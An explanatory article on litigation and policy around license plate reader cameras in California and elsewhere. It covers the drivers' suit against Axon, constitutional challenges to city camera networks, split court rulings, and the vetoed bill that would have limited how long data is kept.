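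McCray Jones acknowledges that Axon has some controls on sharing, but worries about how much else it sells. A department that buys its plate readers, body cameras, drones and evidence storage from different companies keeps them somewhat separate, whereas Axon can connect them all through Fusus. McCray Jones therefore considers relying on a single supplier more dangerous, though Kenosha finds it convenient.

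Flock partly agrees with its critics about the switch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that cities were removing its cameras "without addressing the underlying concerns." Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR that Denver's choice of Axon was surprising because Axon "works with ICE." Axon does have contracts worth millions of dollars with the Department of Homeland Security, for products including body cameras and Tasers. But selling ICE a body camera doesn't give the agency access to Denver's plate data, and Langley has an interest in making a competitor look worse.

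The cities have a good argument about sharing. The search in Texas reached so many cameras because Flock connected them nationwide. If Axon's system works as the company describes, an officer in Texas could not search Fresno's cameras unless Fresno had agreed to share with that officer's department. That would be a substantial improvement, although Flock announced in August that it would keep data for less time and strengthen safeguards on searches. The ACLU found Flock's changes largely unsatisfying.

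The ACLU of Wisconsin is right about most of the other harms. An officer with a valid login can look up a former partner in Axon's system too, though perhaps across fewer cities. Axon's cameras also misread plates, and a local officer could still run a search for ICE, as officers did with Flock.

Sharing settings also can't protect data that the police have to hand over another way. Koebler (2026) reports in *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data* that the federal government has built a huge plate database through a program against drug trafficking. A city that joins such a program could end up sending its readings to federal agents, whichever company made its cameras.

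Axon's cameras may attract less opposition because they are harder to notice. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told NPR that people object to Flock partly because they have learned to recognize its cameras. 404 Media reported that Axon advertises streetlight cameras that blend in with their surroundings. Residents who don't notice the cameras are less likely to ask their council what the police do with the data.

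## What would change if the drivers won?

If the drivers won, every camera would probably stay in place. Under section .54 of the ALPR Privacy Act, the judge could order Axon to pay damages, punitive damages and legal fees, and could issue an injunction. But the Act regulates how companies and agencies handle plate data and lets them keep collecting it. People who want to end or limit the collection have mostly sued cities and counties, usually under the federal or a state constitution.

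### What a court could award

Damages would be at least $2,500 for each driver who wins them. They would compensate for what Axon has already done but wouldn't directly change how it handles plate data.

To win punitive damages, the drivers would have to prove "willful or reckless disregard of the law." That is easier to meet than California's general standard, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. The drivers would point out that Axon discussed California's policy requirement with its ethics board in 2019. Axon would answer that it honestly thought the duty belonged to the police and that no court had ruled otherwise.

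That is a good defense for the early part of the class period. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a company did not recklessly violate a federal credit-reporting law, because it followed a reasonable but mistaken reading of an unclear provision. The case doesn't control a California statute, but a judge might well reason the same way. The defense is weaker from February 2026, when *Bartholomew* and the first suit against Flock gave plate-reader vendors notice of the risk.

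Legal fees could be the largest payment if the judge refuses to certify a class. California courts usually start by multiplying the hours a law firm reasonably spent by a reasonable hourly rate. A firm that spent 4,000 hours at $700 an hour could ask for $2.8 million, even if its only clients were five drivers who won $12,500 between them.

### What an injunction might require

The mildest order would require Axon to publish a policy. Federal judges are supposed to make an injunction no broader than the plaintiffs need, and publication is the obvious remedy for a missing policy. This order would work even if only five drivers sued and there were no class, because anyone could read the policy online.

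Axon could also post a policy before the judge rules and argue that there is nothing left to order. Courts are wary of this tactic, and a defendant who stops a practice during a lawsuit has to show that the practice is unlikely to resume. A late policy wouldn't cancel claims for damages from the years without one. Still, posting one would be cheap, and Axon could include a disclaimer like FlashParking's to avoid conceding that it operates anything.

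A published privacy policy would have some practical value. The Federal Trade Commission treats a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice, so Axon would take a legal risk if it ignored its own policy.

A ruling that Axon is an operator could matter more than the policy. Axon would then have to meet the Act's other requirements, including recording the purpose of each search. In California, it could no longer leave that record to each agency's software settings. The reported claims concern only the missing policy, so the judge might not order this change, but Axon would risk another lawsuit without it.

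The drivers could ask for more, such as an order that bars Axon from processing plate data until it complies. They would argue that an operator without a policy has no right to run the system. But Axon could end such a ban within a day by posting a document it had already written. Judges must also consider the public interest, and few would want to switch off alerts for stolen cars and kidnapping suspects because a policy wasn't posted online. A court would therefore be much more likely to set a deadline for Axon to comply.

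### Could the judge order Axon to delete records?

The drivers have a reasonable argument for deletion. Under *Bartholomew*, they had a right to information in 2024 that a policy posted in 2027 would come too late to provide. Deletion orders also have a precedent of sorts. After the Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users, the company agreed in a 2021 settlement to delete facial recognition software it had developed with their photos.

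But Everalbum controlled its own data, whereas the police own the plate readings under Axon's contracts. The police departments are not defendants, so a federal judge would have to consider whether they should join the case before ordering their records destroyed. Any deletion order would also need exceptions, because some of the records are evidence in criminal cases and prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps a defendant, such as a reading that places the defendant's car far from the crime.

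Many of the records would already be deleted by the time the drivers won. If the judge ruled in January 2029, a city that keeps ordinary readings for 30 days would have none from before December 2028, while a city that keeps them for five years would still have readings from January 2024. A deletion order would matter most in the cities that keep readings longest. If the court did not certify a class, the order might cover only the named drivers' cars.

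The half-plate extracts from Axon's improvement program are easier to challenge because Axon keeps them for its own purposes, but deleting them would do little to protect drivers' privacy.

The judgment would not require a city to remove its cameras, but a large enough one could affect them indirectly. Axon might raise its prices or stop selling plate readers in California, and residents could use a published policy to argue against a contract.

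### Suits aimed at the collection itself

San Jose has 474 plate readers, which took more than 360 million photographs in 2024. Three residents sued the city in federal court on April 15, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose*. They argue that the system violates the Fourth Amendment because police record everyone's movements without a warrant. They want the city to delete photographs and data within 24 hours unless police get a warrant or an exception applies, and they ask for $1 each in damages.

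That order would greatly shrink the database. San Jose keeps its data for 30 days, so at the 2024 rate it holds about 30 million photographs at a time. With a 24-hour limit, it would hold about a million. Police could still receive alerts about wanted cars and search the past day's data, but they could no longer search the past month's.

The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Institute for Justice say searches of the database totaled nearly 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The city's website showed only about 4,000 searches in a 30-day period, so most of the 2.5 million were probably statewide searches by the nearly 300 other agencies with access.

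The suit against San Diego goes further. The local ACLU and the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA) want a judge to end the city's plate-reader contracts and have the cameras removed, according to Daylight San Diego's *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego* (2026). KESQ's *San Diego, SDPD sued over automated license plate readers* (2026) reports that they filed the suit in state court on September 29 and that it concerns at least 500 cameras. They argue that such a dense network violates the privacy right in California's constitution, and they also want the city to delete all the data, according to two news reports reposted by PANA, *ACLU asks court to compel San Diego to do away with Flock* (2026) and *ACLU sues city of San Diego and SDPD* (2026).

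Four women sued Westchester County, a large suburb of New York City, on June 9. The county has nearly 600 license plate readers and a database of 1.6 billion scans, which it has allegedly shared with more than 50 outside agencies, including ICE. ABC News' *Motorists sue Westchester County over 1.6 billion license plate scans* (2026) reports that the cameras recorded one woman's car more than 2,400 times and another's 1,134 times, or roughly once a day, between 2023 and 2026. The women say the program violates New York's constitution and the county never properly authorized it.

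| Defendant | Main legal basis | What the plaintiffs want | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon | ALPR Privacy Act | Damages and an end to the alleged unlawful handling of data | Filed November 3, 2026 |
| San Jose (*Tan*) | Fourth Amendment | Deletion within 24 hours unless police have a warrant | Judge heard the city's motion to dismiss on October 1 |
| San Diego | California constitution | No more plate readers, and deletion of all data | Filed September 29, 2026 |
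| Westchester County | New York constitution and lack of authorization | An end to the program | Filed June 9, 2026 |

These plaintiffs sued governments partly because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government. A private company can violate it only when acting on the government's behalf, and plaintiffs would have to prove that it was. The San Jose residents also rely on section 1983, a federal civil rights statute that covers people and cities acting under state authority.

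An order against San Diego would apply whichever camera company the city used. If a court only ordered Flock to leave, the city could hire Axon instead. But a case against a city or county usually changes practices only there, while an order against Axon could affect its customers across California.

One San Francisco driver tried to combine the two approaches in December 2025, when he sued the city under both the Fourth Amendment and the ALPR Privacy Act. He asked the court to order the city to shut down its Flock cameras and delete the data. He dropped the case a month later, before the city had responded, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moore v. City and County of San Francisco*, so the court never decided whether the Act could support such an order.

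### How courts have ruled on the constitution

Police have won most of these cases. In January 2026, a federal judge in Virginia ruled against two residents who had challenged the city of Norfolk's cameras. The opinion, *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), notes that courts have "almost uniformly" held that police don't conduct a search when they photograph plates on public roads or look them up in a database. But the judge wrote that plate readers could "someday" become unconstitutionally intrusive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk's License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026).

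The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states. In its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the Policing Project at New York University, which also represents the Westchester drivers, urged the court to reverse the decision. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

As of July 2025, no federal appeals court had decided whether searching a plate database is a search under the Fourth Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In *United States v. Yang* (2020), most of the Ninth Circuit panel ruled against the defendant because he had kept a rental car past its due date, and only one judge addressed that question.

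The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the police in March 2026. A plate reader in Gautier, Mississippi, had alerted an officer to a car linked to Elijah Porter, who was wanted for aggravated assault. The officer stopped Porter and found a pistol with a device that turned it into a machine gun. Judge Smith (2026), in *United States v. Porter*, wrote that the plate reader had not invaded any reasonable expectation of privacy.

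That reasoning depended partly on the system's limited coverage. Gautier had no more than about ten cameras, and the officer had failed to find Porter after earlier alerts. The court contrasted this with phone records, which can show that a person is inside a home or a doctor's office. A lawyer for the San Jose residents could accept this and still argue that 474 cameras are different. The Fifth Circuit's decision also doesn't bind courts in California.

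The Supreme Court has since given opponents of the cameras a new argument. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided three months after *Porter*, it held that police conduct a search when they obtain people's location history from Google. Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma relied on *Chatrie* and *Carpenter* in *United States v. Kyle*, decided at the start of October. A Tulsa County deputy had searched Flock's database for a car with California plates and typed "traffic violation" as one of the reasons, though the deputy hadn't seen one, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. The judge held that the search violated the Fourth Amendment and excluded the evidence.

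Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected that reasoning in late November. He wrote that a car has to pass a camera to be recorded and that the database gives only "a snapshot" of where it was, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). He also declined to speculate about what Flock's cameras might do in the future. "Snapshot" is a fair description of one sighting, but less so of 50 in a month.

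Commentators disagree about where the courts are heading. Reason calls the Oklahoma decision an exception to an almost unbroken series of defeats. The law professor Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent state and federal cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason is right about the record so far, but many of the older decisions came before *Chatrie*, so that record is a poor guide to how appeals courts will rule.

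Even the Oklahoma ruling didn't turn off any cameras, because excluding evidence helps only one defendant in one prosecution. A ruling for the residents in *Tan* would do far more, but the judge had not issued one by late October, and the next scheduled conference is in March 2027.

California's state courts could also decide the issue. In October a Santa Clara County judge dismissed the separate state suit against San Jose that Menconi described. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, say the judge ignored how revealing location data becomes as it accumulates. Their organization, EFF, represents the plaintiffs along with the ACLU. The groups are appealing, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026).

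None of these rulings could make Axon liable for a missing policy. But if a court held that drivers have a privacy interest in a month of plate readings, the drivers suing Axon would find it easier to show a concrete injury in federal court.

### The attorney general's suit against El Cajon

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying to enforce the Act's limits on sharing. In October 2025 he sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, to stop its police from giving plate data to agencies in other states. Coffey (2026) reports in *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* that the case was still in court a year later. There doesn't seem to have been a final ruling since.

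A win for Bonta would let El Cajon keep its cameras and share their data within California. It would matter to other cities because the Act doesn't explicitly exclude agencies in Texas or Arizona from the term "public agency." It would matter less to Axon because the complaint, as reported, doesn't accuse the company of illegal sharing.

### The bill that would have tightened the Act

A policy from Axon would not delete any of the plate readings that agencies have stored. Senate Bill 274, by Senator Sabrina Cervantes, would have required public agencies to delete readings after 60 days unless they matched an authorized hotlist. It passed both houses of the legislature on September 13, 2025. For a camera that reads 20,000 plates a day, an agency with a five-year retention period would have gone from 36.5 million stored records to 1.2 million, plus matches.

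The bill would also have required a case number for nearly every search, in place of a typed reason such as "investigation." Under new contracts, vendors would have had to turn off sharing and national database access by default, and agencies would have been allowed to share data only with other California law enforcement. The state's Department of Justice would have audited agencies at random every year, if the legislature funded the audits.

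One badly drafted provision allowed police to use plate data only to find vehicles or people reasonably suspected of involvement in a crime. Read literally, it would have barred them from using the data to find a missing person who wasn't a suspect, even though the bill authorized hotlists of missing people.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He objected that police might not realize they needed a reading until more than 60 days had passed, particularly in cold cases. This is a real drawback, but any time limit has it, and some California agencies already accept it. The Highway Patrol has a 60-day limit for ordinary readings, and San Jose cut its retention period from a year to 30 days.

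The bill would not have settled whether Axon is an operator, but each side could cite its wording. It referred to "vendors, manufacturers, or suppliers" separately from operators, which fits Axon's view that the two are different. It also exempted contractors that run parking for airports, which helps the drivers, because those contractors would hardly have needed an exemption if a company working for a public agency could never be an operator. Neither point should count for much, since the bill never became law and a different legislature wrote the definition of "operator" in 2015.

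No later bill appears to have added a general retention limit to the Act. The next legislature convenes on December 7, 2026, and a new governor takes office in January. Supporters of a 60-day limit could therefore try again under a governor other than Newsom.
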